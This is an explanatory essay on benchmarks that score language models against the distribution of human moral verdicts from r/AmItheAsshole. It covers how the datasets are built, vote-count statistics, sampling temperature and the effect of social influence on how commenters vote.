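# Measuring how well language models reproduce human moral disagreement

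## Why a moral benchmark might keep every verdict and not just the majority's

A moral benchmark compares a language model's moral judgments with some standard. In one family of these benchmarks, the standard comes from ordinary people. Each item pairs a real-life anecdote with readers' verdicts on who, if anyone, was in the wrong. Researchers have usually kept only one verdict per anecdote and marked the model right or wrong against it. A smaller body of work keeps the verdict distribution, meaning the share of readers who gave each possible verdict, and scores a model by how closely it reproduces those shares.

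Tests of both sorts belong to descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right or wrong. Prescriptive, or normative, ethics concerns what really is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* points out that an outsider can accept an accurate account of a group's morality without drawing any conclusion about how to behave. An anthropologist, for example, may report that a society forbids a certain food and still eat it. Similarly, a high score on one of these benchmarks is evidence that a model can predict what certain people would say, but not that those people are right. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) draw a similar distinction for engineers in *SCRUPLES*, the paper that introduced an early dataset of 32,000 such anecdotes. People have to decide which norms to build into a system, and the system also has to anticipate the norms of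 the communities it works in. Their dataset addresses only the second task.

### The forum and its five verdicts

The anecdotes come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with their reasons and, by convention, one of five abbreviations. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) uses definitions taken from the forum, in which four of the abbreviations stand for the possible combinations of answers to two yes-or-no questions and the fifth is for declining to answer.

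| Abbreviation | Stands for | Is the poster at fault? | Is the other party at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | Yes | No |
| NTA | Not the asshole | No | Yes |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Yes | Yes |
| NAH | No assholes here | No | No |
| INFO | More information needed | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Users also vote each other's comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot attaches an official verdict to the thread. According to Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, the bot takes the verdict of the top-scoring comment, where the score is upvotes minus downvotes. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe the same rule. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes a different one, in which the bot adds up the upvotes of all the comments that carry each abbreviation.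 If a single YTA comment has 900 upvotes and ten NTA comments have 200 each, the poster is at fault under the first rule but not under the second, where NTA wins by 2,000 upvotes to 900. The bot doesn't count commenters under either rule, so the official verdict may not be the one that most of them gave.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from the forum. They also checked whether its crude question works as a moral one, and found that its verdicts correspond closely to moral judgments. But 44 percent of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and Yudkin and colleagues concede that asking who is "the asshole" may lead people to judge character more than conduct. A benchmark built on this forum therefore mainly describes the forum's own morality.

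### Two anecdotes with the same label

One poster in the Scruples dataset opened the door to an insurance salesperson in uniform, said "Sorry, not interested" before the salesperson could speak, and closed it. A friend thought this was rude, but the poster thought it had saved both the poster and the salesperson some time. All seven commenters who gave a verdict answered NTA ("not the asshole"), which Lourie and colleagues record as seven votes against the salesperson.

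In an invented case, a woman has promised to drive her brother to the airport at five in the morning. He is unpleasant to her over dinner the night before, and she tells him to call a taxi. Eight people comment. Five say she is not the asshole (NTA), and three say she is (YTA).

Both stories are labeled NTA if only the majority verdict is kept, but their consensus scores, the share of judges who gave the most common verdict, are 1.0 for the salesperson and 0.625 for the airport. A model that treats both cases as beyond dispute would get full marks. So would a model that expects nearly everyone to side with the poster at the door but only three in five to side with the sister, because it also picks NTA twice. The label is also fragile when opinion is divided. If two of the five judges who excused the sister had gone the other way, the correct answer would have been YTA, and a model that put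 her support at 60 percent would have been marked wrong.

In one thread from Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asked a sibling to go into a shop and buy her emergency contraception, and the sibling told her to do it herself. The top comment was a furious YTA. Of the seven models that read the story, two answered YTA, two NTA, two NAH and one ESH, so five of the seven were wrong when scored against the official verdict. We can't tell from that verdict alone whether each of those five answers was unusual or one that many commenters shared.

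Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that earlier work typically reduced the judgments on a post to a single label, taken from the majority or the most upvoted comment. They keep the individual judgments instead. Merging verdict categories is a milder reduction. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), which studies how the gender of the people in a story affects a model's verdict, counts ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA, and drops INFO. The merged labels show whether a commenter blamed the poster, but not whether they blamed the other party. This suits a study of whether models blame posters, but a thread with four NTA and four NAH comments would look unanimous, although half of its commenters blamed the other party and half blamed nobody.

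People use the information about disagreement that a single label leaves out. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,159 participants gave verdicts on dilemmas from the forum. Some were then shown what fraction of its users agreed and disagreed with them, and all were asked again. Responses weakened, meaning that the participant switched verdict or lost confidence, in 15.9 percent of cases with this information and 5.3 percent without it. The more disagreement participants saw, the more often their responses weakened. Among those who had room to become more confident, confidence rose in 25.9 percent of cases with the information and 8.6 percent without it. A reader therefore learns something different from a seven-to-nothing vote than from a five-to-three vote, although these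 results don't prove that people ought to defer to a forum.

### Whether the minority is noise

A benchmark could reasonably keep only the majority verdict, because some commenters skim, misread the story or type the wrong abbreviation. If every anecdote had one correct reading and all dissent came from such mistakes, the majority verdict would be that reading, and a model that reproduced the split would be reproducing mistakes.

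Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption in natural language inference, where people read one sentence and judge whether a second is likely to be true. Researchers had long settled such items by majority vote or averaging. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each of about 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets to 50 paid raters, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had an average of 39 ratings per pair.

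The researchers reasoned that careless errors should scatter around one true answer in a single bell curve, while real differences of interpretation should produce two or more humps that reappear when new people rate the same pair. For each pair, they held back ten ratings, fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted those ten. For most pairs the mixture predicted no better, and people agreed on one answer. For about 20 percent, however, a sizeable second group appeared, and overall the extra humps improved predictions of the held-back ratings. In one case, raters disagreed about whether to "swat" something is necessarily to do it forcefully, which is unlikely to be a careless error.

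More information did not bring people together either. In a separate exploratory test, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when raters saw single words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring, which could account for part of the increase. Fatigue is a weaker explanation for the tendency to form separate camps, which rose between words and sentences and then stayed level.

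Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that tests should require models to predict the full distribution of human answers, and Lourie and colleagues cite them as a reason to do the same with moral verdicts. This is an argument by analogy. The paid raters worked independently, whereas forum commenters choose their threads and can read one another's comments before writing, so the figure of 20 percent does not carry over. Still, anyone who discards the minority's verdicts now needs some reason to think they are noise.

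### How a language model arrives at a verdict

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run it over a very large body of writing and adjust it to assign a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The writing used in the first stage includes Reddit, so it may already contain the anecdotes and verdicts used to test the model. Researchers call this problem data contamination.

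When the model answers a question, it computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Researchers call this random drawing "sampling", and it explains why the same question can get different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

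p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives NTA a probability of 70 percent and YTA 30 percent. The same scores yield about 84 and 16 percent at temperature 0.5, and about 60 and 40 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the software takes the most likely token. *Heads or Tails* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated coin, where a model that leans only slightly towards heads will answer "Heads" every time at temperature 0.

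### The majority, the split and a varied set of answers

A researcher could use the airport story to test whether a model can predict the majority verdict, predict the split, or produce a varied set of answers. In the first test, the model has to name the verdict most commenters gave, which is NTA. In the second, it has to estimate the share who gave each verdict, which is about 62 percent NTA and 38 percent YTA. In the third, it gets the story eight separate times, gives one verdict each time, and should produce roughly five NTAs and three YTAs. Even a model that sampled perfectly from the human split would hit exactly five and three in only about 28 percent of such batches. A model can do well at one of these tests and badly at another.

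Research on other subjective labels, such as hate speech and emotion, suggests that a method can be better at estimating how people split without being better at identifying the majority label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of questioning a model in 120 matched settings. They asked it either what proportion of people would apply a label, or ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. On a random sample of items, asking for the proportion came closer to the human split in 92.5 percent of the settings, but was better at identifying the majority label in only 28.3 percent.

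In a more extreme case, a model could state a split but not produce answers that varied to match it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, one choice per call. At temperature 1 it chose A in all 200 calls, though it answered 70 and 30 when asked to describe the distribution. Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. On some of their tasks the scores of the top two tokens differed by 14, and by the formula above a gap of that size yields a 70/30 split only at a temperature near 17, while the provider's maximum is 2.

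That description was easy, since the prompt contained the numbers. In a harder test, the model had to estimate the public's answers to 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It was 0.22 when the model stated the distribution directly and 0.46 when they pooled the answers it gave while playing 100 imaginary respondents. The later stages of training seem to cause much of the error. In OLMo-2, a model family whose developers have released the models from every stage, the average distance from a requested distribution grew from 0.236 after training on text alone to 0.442 at the end of the instruction stages.

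Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already named this the knowledge-to-simulation gap in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. In their tests, a model's error was 9 to 44 percent larger, depending on the model, when it wrote out a string of 30 sample answers than when it stated the percentages. The gap persists in later models. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Sample What You Say* that prompting and changes to the sampling settings reduce it only partly, and they propose a method of training models to sample from the distributions they state.

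Moral benchmarks differ in which of these tasks they set. Lourie and colleagues have a model predict the split directly. Russo and colleagues put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments and count the model's verdicts. A model that answers NTA every time to the airport story would do badly on their measure, even if it could state the correct percentages when asked.

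## How anecdotes and votes are turned into a benchmark

A thread on r/AmItheAsshole contains a story and some verdicts with reasons, along with jokes, moderators' notices and arguments between commenters. To score a model against the verdict distribution, researchers need a clean copy of the story and a count of the people who gave each verdict. They have extracted these in quite different ways, and their choices determine what the benchmark can measure about a model.

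### From threads to vote counts

Lourie and colleagues built Scruples from real threads because published stories, fiction or non-fiction, probably misrepresent the situations people ordinarily meet. They also wanted to avoid examples that paid workers write to order, which often contain accidental clues that a model can exploit without understanding the situation. They took posts and comments from November 2018 to April 2019 out of Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit, and processed them with hand-written rules.

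Some of these rules removed unusable material, such as deleted posts, moderators' comments and very short texts. The researchers checked samples of 625 posts and 625 comments by hand and found that 56.2 percent of the posts and 20.5 percent of the comments should be removed. The rules gave the same result as the manual check for 99 percent of the posts and 95 percent of the comments.

The forum requires every title to begin with a tag. AITA ("am I the asshole") marks something the poster has done, WIBTA ("would I be the asshole") marks something the poster is considering, and META marks a discussion of the forum itself. Scruples includes AITA and WIBTA posts, recording which type each one is, and leaves out META posts.

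Posters can edit their stories after the comments come in, and an edit such as "OK, I get it, I'll apologise to her" would reveal to a model how the vote went. A bot on the forum copies each story into the comments as the poster first submitted it. Lourie and colleagues used this copy, and discarded the post if they couldn't find one.

The verdict counts include only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post. Replies to other commenters are less likely to be about the story or to give an independent opinion. Even top-level comments are not fully independent, although the page puts the response form above other people's comments.

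A program then searched each comment for the five abbreviations and for phrases such as "everyone sucks here", allowing for some misspellings. If a comment contained two verdicts, the program took the first, unless a word like "but" or "however" came between them. So "I wanted to say NTA, but YTA" should count as YTA.

The table below shows how common each verdict was among the judgments on 2,500 of the anecdotes, and how well the program recognised it in the hand-checked sample. Precision is the share of the program's labels that were right, recall is the share of true verdicts it found, and F1 combines the two.

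| Verdict | Share of judgments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA (poster at fault) | 29.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| NTA (other party at fault) | 54.4% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ESH (both at fault) | 4.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| NAH (nobody at fault) | 8.9% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| INFO (more information needed) | 2.1% | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The average F1 is 0.92, which is good for a set of search patterns. The program missed 22 percent of INFO verdicts and 14 percent of NAH verdicts, but only 6 percent of NTA verdicts, so the recorded splits probably understate how many people blamed nobody or withheld judgment. The INFO figure is rough, since at these frequencies a sample of 625 comments would contain only about a dozen INFO verdicts.

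The finished dataset has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments. Lourie and colleagues split the anecdotes into 27,766 for training, 2,500 for development and 2,500 for the final test. The average anecdote has 19 judgments but the median is eight, because a few very busy threads raise the average. Lourie and colleagues also released the code that builds the dataset from downloaded posts and comments, so others can apply the same procedure to later months.

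### Ten thousand paired actions

A verdict distribution shows how many people thought the poster was in the wrong, but not how serious they thought it was. A forum might be equally unanimous about a forgotten thank-you and a theft. Lourie and colleagues therefore made a companion dataset, the Dilemmas, with 10,000 pairs of actions and votes on which action in each pair is less ethical.

The actions come from the anecdotes' titles, which were converted by rule into short phrases such as "not offering to pick up my friend". This worked for 94.4 percent of the anecdotes. The actions were then paired at random, with no action in more than two pairs, and five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on each pair. The development and test pairs each received five more votes, partly to estimate how well people do at the task.

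In one pair, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. In another, three thought it worse to make a roommate pay for shared food, and two thought it worse to be hurt that a friend had an abortion.

Unlike on the forum, every pair received the same number of votes, and the workers had no comment thread to sway them. But they judged a phrase without its story, and they had to pick one action even if they saw nothing wrong with either. Lourie and colleagues suspect that random pairing made the choice harder, since the two actions are often unrelated and neither is clearly worse. A three-to-two vote may therefore reflect an odd question as much as a moral disagreement.

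The vetting of workers raises a similar doubt. To help decide which workers to admit, the researchers used MACE, a statistical method that estimates each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it could also exclude careful people with unusual moral views, a drawback in a dataset meant to record disagreement.

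For 20 of the pairs, the researchers recruited 1,000 additional workers, which let them check whether a few underlying traits explain who votes which way, as a psychological theory of a small number of "moral foundations" might suggest. A simple linear model of such traits explained little of the variation. The random pairing may partly explain that too.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues started with every dilemma posted to the forum between July and December 2024, a total of 22,451 posts with 684,360 direct replies. They kept the comments that said NTA or YTA, along with the commenters' reasons, and dropped those with the other three verdicts. NTA became "acceptable" and YTA became "unacceptable". The researchers then had a model rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2 percent whose new version it never classified as a forum post. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments,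 an average of 32 each.

The researchers computed a consensus score for each dilemma and sorted the dilemmas into five bands, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0. Three bands hold 324 dilemmas and two hold 323, which is suspiciously even. Bands of fixed width normally hold unequal numbers, but these are the counts that result from dividing 1,618 dilemmas into five groups as equally as possible.

Russo and colleagues describe the bands as fixed in width and don't explain why they hold equal numbers of dilemmas. The researchers apparently didn't draw equal numbers from each band and discard the rest, because the filter alone leaves 7.2 percent of 22,451, or about 1,616, which is nearly the exact size of the dataset. They may have ranked the dilemmas by consensus and cut the list into fifths, but then the edges of the bands would not fall at 0.6, 0.7 and so on. Anyone who wants to rely on results for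 a particular band should first recompute the scores from the judgments.

The reported verdict shares don't add up to 100 percent. The version published in March 2026 gives 63 percent YTA and 27 percent NTA, a total of 90 percent, although the dataset has only those two verdicts. The three discarded verdicts can't explain the missing 10 percent, because Russo and colleagues also report that NTA and YTA account for 98.6 percent of all comments. In their July 2025 preprint, they instead gave 63 percent for NTA and 27 percent for YTA, and applied these figures to the comments before filtering.

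The preprint's order is more plausible. In Scruples, NTA outnumbers YTA by about 65 to 35 if we ignore the other verdicts, and if 27 is a misprint for 37, the total would be 100. This is only a guess, and the filtered dilemmas may not resemble the forum as a whole. The order matters because a model that always calls the poster's behaviour acceptable will miss the human share by about 37 percentage points on average if 63 percent of the judgments are NTA and the rest YTA, but by about 63 points if the order is reversed.

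The paper's figure of 42 replies per post is also hard to reconcile with its totals, which give about 30. These discrepancies don't show that the underlying judgments are wrong, but recounting the judgments is safer than relying on the summary figures.

### Keeping only the anecdotes on which people agree

A test of whether a model understands basic morality might leave out disputed cases, as *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) does with ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios covering justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Some commonsense items are a sentence or two long. The longer ones come from r/AmItheAsshole and include only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement among voters.

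Here each upvote on a comment counts as a vote, whereas Scruples counts each commenter as one vote. One popular comment can therefore supply nearly all the votes a post needs to pass the threshold. The researchers also discarded items with the more common label until the two labels were equally frequent, so a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time. They excluded edited posts from the test sets, which guards against the leak that Scruples prevents by using the bot's copy.

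With a threshold this high, a single label loses very little information about the vote. A model that treats the majority verdict as unanimous will be off by at most 5 percentage points on any item that meets it, compared with 45 points on a dilemma with a consensus score of 0.55. Mistakes are also easier to interpret. If a model condemns something that 95 percent of voters excused, it has probably misread the story or failed to learn a widely shared norm, rather than sided with a sizable minority.

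The main test contains no divisive cases, so it can't be used to test whether a model recognises them. The researchers separately collected about 1,000 contentious posts, on which the vote was within 10 points of an even split. These can be used to test whether a model becomes less confident when people are divided, but not whether it can tell a 60/40 case from an 80/20 one, because neither set includes cases between near-even and near-unanimous.

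ETHICS remains in use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as a test of moral reasoning, alongside the Commonsense Norm Bank, a larger collection that combines commonsense items from ETHICS with examples from other datasets. Anyone who uses such a collection also inherits the earlier researchers' choices about which items to include.

### Five verdicts or two

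In one Scruples anecdote, the poster has designed a whole 30-to-45-minute workout around one cable machine at the gym and wonders about the etiquette. Nine people voted: five YTA, one NTA, one NAH and two INFO.

With all five verdicts, the most common one has five votes out of nine, or 56 percent. Chen and colleagues merge ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA. On that rule the vote is five to two, and the consensus score is 0.71. If we keep only YTA and NTA, as in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, the vote is five to one and the score is 0.83. The same nine comments would thus put the anecdote in the middle consensus band under one rule and in the second-highest under the other. (The figure of 56 percent isn't comparable with either, since with five options the top share can fall as low as 20 percent.)

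Dropping a verdict can hide disagreement altogether. Suppose four people say NTA and four say ESH. All eight blame the other party, but only the four who say ESH also blame the poster. Merging ESH into the votes against the poster gives a four-to-four split, whereas dropping ESH leaves only the four NTA votes and makes the case look unanimous.

How much this matters depends on how common the dropped verdicts are, and that differs widely between the two datasets. ESH, NAH and INFO make up 15.8 percent of the judgments in the Scruples sample, but only 1.4 percent of the comments that Russo and colleagues collected in 2024. The forum's habits may have changed in five years, or the researchers may have recognised verdicts differently. If the older figure is closer to the truth, dropping the three verdicts removes a substantial share of the judgments.

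Using only two verdicts reduces each human split to a single number, so a model's error is just the difference between two percentages. Keeping all five lets researchers test whether a model can tell shared blame from no blame, or can predict when people will want more information. But the rarer verdicts need a lot of votes. If each commenter has a 4.8 percent chance of saying ESH, about two-thirds of threads with eight commenters will contain no ESH verdicts, and their recorded share of zero will be too low.

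### Many anecdotes or many votes

Scruples covers many situations, most of them with few votes. Chen and colleagues instead used MoralMoments, a dataset with only 135 dilemmas but 54,827 verdicts, at least 50 for each dilemma and about 406 on average. They needed accurate percentages because they planned to show them to the participants in their experiment.

If a fraction p of the forum would say NTA and n people comment independently, the typical chance error in the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an evenly divided forum, this is about 18 percentage points with eight votes, 9 points with 32 votes and 2.5 points with 406. The real errors may be larger because commenters are not fully independent.

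Small vote counts also make opinion look more settled than it is. The consensus score is the share of votes on the leading side, so chance can push an evenly divided forum's score above 0.5 but never below it. Such a forum's score will average 0.64 with eight votes, 0.57 with 32, and 0.52 with 406. With 32 votes, about 22 percent of evenly divided dilemmas would land above the 0.5–0.6 consensus band. With eight votes, 73 percent would, since only a four-to-four tie falls within the band.

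It is hard to say much about any one anecdote in Scruples from its eight votes, or to sort the anecdotes reliably by how divisive they are. The dataset is better suited to comparing models by their average scores, because every model is scored against the same noisy counts and the chance errors largely cancel over 2,500 test anecdotes. The wide range of stories is also useful for training a model, and makes a good score less likely to depend on a few familiar topics. That risk is greater with the 135 dilemmas of Chen and colleagues, although they reduced it by choosing dilemmas from 32 topics.

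When the number of votes varies between threads, researchers also have to decide whether to weight anecdotes or votes equally. Weighting anecdotes equally gives a thread with three votes as much influence as one with three thousand, while weighting votes equally makes the result mostly reflect the threads with the most votes. Requiring a minimum number of votes, such as 50 in MoralMoments or 100 in ETHICS, also favors popular threads, but less strongly.

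### The forum's own mix or a balanced one

Lourie and colleagues did not select anecdotes by how much people agreed about them, so Scruples has roughly the mix of easy and divisive cases that the forum had in those months, apart from the posts their rules removed. An average score on it estimates how well a model would do on a typical post. Its weakness is that a typical post may not be very divisive. Chen and colleagues included extra controversial posts to cover the whole range.

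Putting the same number of dilemmas in each consensus band provides enough dilemmas to estimate error separately at every level of disagreement, but it changes what the overall average means. A model that always gives the majority verdict has an error of 1 minus the consensus score on each dilemma. Using the midpoints of the bands, the average consensus score is 0.75, so this model's average error is 0.25, which is about the average error Russo and colleagues report for the best single models.

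Suppose that half of all posts on the real forum fall in the top band, and the other four bands hold 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, in descending order of consensus. With these made-up shares, the same model would have an average error of 0.15, even though it is no better at predicting people. The errors in each band are therefore more informative than the overall average, and someone who knows how common each band is on the forum can use them to calculate the average error for posts there.

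Selection rules unrelated to agreement can also change the mix of anecdotes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, covering all five verdicts, and excludes posts of fewer than 1,000 characters. That minimum would have removed one of the most evenly divided anecdotes in Scruples, which is only a couple of lines long. It is about keeping quiet while a friend cheats on his wife, and commenters split eight to seven on it.

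Researchers who are mainly interested in hard cases can select posts for disagreement. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from the same three months and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. They wanted to see how language models argue with one another about blame, and easy cases would have given the models less to argue about. Before any debate, two models gave the same verdict on 53 to 66 percent of these posts, depending on the pair. The models would probably have agreed more often on an ordinary sample of the forum's posts.

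## What the spread of human verdicts measures

Anyone who scores a model against a forum's split assumes that the split reflects how much people disagree about right and wrong. Lourie and colleagues treat the share of votes for a verdict as an estimate of the probability that a community member holds that opinion. But people with the same moral views can vote differently because they make different guesses about facts the story leaves out or use the labels differently. When only a few people vote, chance alone can produce a split. And commenters who have read one another's verdicts may seem to agree more than they would have on their own.

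### Values, missing facts and labels

Russo and colleagues give the example of a poster who won't pay for a brother's graduate school. The poster can afford it but has two children. One commenter thinks the poster is wrong because family comes first, and another thinks the poster is right because the children have the stronger claim. The commenters might agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts because they rank the same obligations differently. Researchers hope to capture this kind of disagreement.

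A third commenter thinks the poster should pay if it wouldn't put the children at risk. The summary of the story doesn't settle whether it would. Readers who accept this principle will vote YTA (the poster is at fault) if they imagine a family with large savings, and NTA (the poster is not) if they imagine one that is only just comfortable. The forum has a verdict for such cases, INFO, but it accounts for only 4.5 percent of the more than seven million verdicts, from 2013 to April 2020, in the collection from which Chen and colleagues drew their dilemmas. Many commenters presumably guess the missing facts and vote on that basis.

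More facts would not necessarily bring people who disagree closer together. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) studied this outside morality by asking five people whether a photograph's caption made a further statement true, made it false or left it open. The same five people then judged the statement against the photograph, which can show details that the caption omits. Disagreement fell for 63 of the 225 statements and rose for 85. The five were also fairly confident when they disagreed, averaging about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6 on statements that split them three to two.

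This is only weak evidence about moral anecdotes. The photograph replaced the caption, so it could remove information as well as add it, and the researchers chose statements whose answers were likely to change. A more direct test would use two versions of the graduate school story, one in which the fees would use up the children's savings and one in which they wouldn't. If readers agreed within each version, the original split was mostly about facts, but if they stayed divided, it was more likely about values.

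The labels can also lead readers who agree to vote differently. One reader may think the refusal was wrong but that a worried parent is hardly an "asshole", and vote NTA. Another may think the same and vote YTA, because the forum has no milder way to say that the poster did wrong. Chen and colleagues' instructions for rating how confident commenters sound suggest that people use the verdicts loosely. They describe comments that say YTA but also blame the other party, which by the forum's definitions should be ESH, and comments that say NAH but suggest that someone may be in the wrong.

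Some people have mixed views about a single case. In a thread about a parent who made the children wash their clothes in the bathtub, one commenter answered "50% YTA, 50% NTA", blaming the parent for not teaching them to use the machine but approving of making them do laundry. The rule that Lourie and colleagues used for comments with two verdicts would count this as one vote for YTA. If eight people all held this mixed view and each typed a single verdict, the thread could split four to four even though they all agreed.

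A vote share also leaves out how strongly people hold their views. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate the certainty of every comment in their dataset, after checking its ratings against those of four human annotators on 200 other comments. In a thread about someone who called a friend fat after the friend called her a twig, 54 percent of commenters blamed the poster and 46 percent didn't. Only 39 percent of those who blamed her sounded certain, compared with 90 percent of those who didn't. A model that predicted the 54 to 46 split would score perfectly without capturing this difference.

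It is hard to know how much of a typical split comes from each source. The best clue may be how participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment explained keeping or changing their verdicts. About 37 percent of the explanations mentioned context, such as someone's intentions, tone or missing information, while 35 percent mentioned fairness, rights or responsibility and 22 percent mentioned harm. One explanation could fall into several categories. People's understanding of what happened therefore seems to matter about as much as the principles they cite. However, a language model sorted the explanations, and its labels for context matched a human expert's only moderately well.

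A model could therefore match the human split partly by predicting how readers fill gaps in a story or how the forum uses its abbreviations, neither of which is a fact about people's moral values.

### What eight votes can establish

Suppose that the eight people who commented on the airport story were a random sample of the forum. Five of them said NTA, which is 62.5 percent. To find out which true shares are compatible with that result, we can use the Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well with small samples. It includes every true share p that satisfies

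|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of votes. The right-hand side is the largest gap we would expect from chance in about 95 percent of samples.

| Votes for NTA | Observed share | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 31% to 86% |
| 20 of 32 | 62.5% | 45% to 77% |
| 254 of 406 | 62.6% | 58% to 67% |
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% to 100% |

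With five votes out of eight, we can't tell whether most of the forum sides with the sister. Eight is the median number of votes in Scruples. Even 32 votes, the average in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, are too few to identify the majority. About 400 are enough to identify it and to estimate the share who side with the sister to within 5 percentage points.

The last row is the insurance salesperson story, on which all seven commenters agreed. Its interval overlaps with that of the airport story, so the forum might be divided to the same degree on both. If 75 percent of the forum would say NTA in each case, neither result would be strange, because seven votes would be unanimous about 13 percent of the time and eight would split five to three in favor of NTA about 21 percent of the time.

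Researchers use the best achievable score to estimate how much of a model's error is unavoidable with so few votes. More votes per anecdote would reduce that error, but halving the margin takes about four times as many. For an evenly divided forum, about 100 votes give a margin of 10 points either way, and nearly 400 give a margin of 5. The dilemmas in MoralMoments, Chen and colleagues' dataset, have between 51 and 3,950 votes each, with a median of 215. The margin is about 7 points at the median and 13 points for the smallest thread.

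### When voters can read one another

All these margins assume that people vote independently. If early comments sway later ones, a long thread contains less information than its vote count suggests. Statisticians often express this as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two votes in the same thread that comes from influence and not from the story itself. Nobody seems to have measured ρ on this forum, but even a small value matters. If it were 0.05, then 8 votes would be worth about 6 independent ones, 32 would be worth about 13, and 406 would be worth only 19. However long the thread became, it could never be worth more than 20.

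Chen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence so far that seeing other people's verdicts changes how someone judges these stories. They began with 102,998 posts and kept the 9,998 that had at least 50 usable verdicts. After excluding rare and distressing topics, they randomly drew 105 dilemmas where the minority held 30 to 50 percent of the vote and 30 where it held less.

The researchers recruited 2,159 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read two dilemmas, said whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. After giving their first verdict, one group saw what percentage of the forum agreed and disagreed with them. Another saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, but not how large the sides were. A third saw both kinds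 of information, and the control group saw neither and chose a topic label for the story instead. Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again.

| Information shown | Judgment weakened | Verdict changed | Confidence rose, where it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Size of each side | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
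| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

Seeing the forum's split tripled the rate at which people weakened their judgments, either by changing their verdict or by becoming less confident. The effect was much stronger on people who learned that they were in the minority. Of these, 27.3 percent weakened their judgment, compared with 7.9 percent of those in the majority. Among people who could have become more confident, 35.1 percent of those in the majority did so, compared with 14.4 percent of those in the minority.

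Other people's certainty also mattered. When participants saw only how certain each side was, 18.5 percent weakened their view if their own side sounded less certain than the other, compared with 5.3 percent if it sounded at least as certain. When they also saw the size of each side, their opponents' certainty had no clear effect of its own, but the certainty of people who agreed with them still made them less likely to weaken their view.

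Participants in the minority were thus more likely to change their verdicts, while those in the majority grew surer of theirs. If the same thing happens on the forum, its recorded splits will be more lopsided than its members' independent opinions. But the effect of seeing a split once is probably small. Using Chen and colleagues' statistical model of who changes verdict, we can roughly estimate that on a dilemma with a split of 62.5 to 37.5 percent, about 14 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority would switch after seeing the numbers. The majority would gain about 5 percentage points, lose about 3, and end up with roughly 65 percent.

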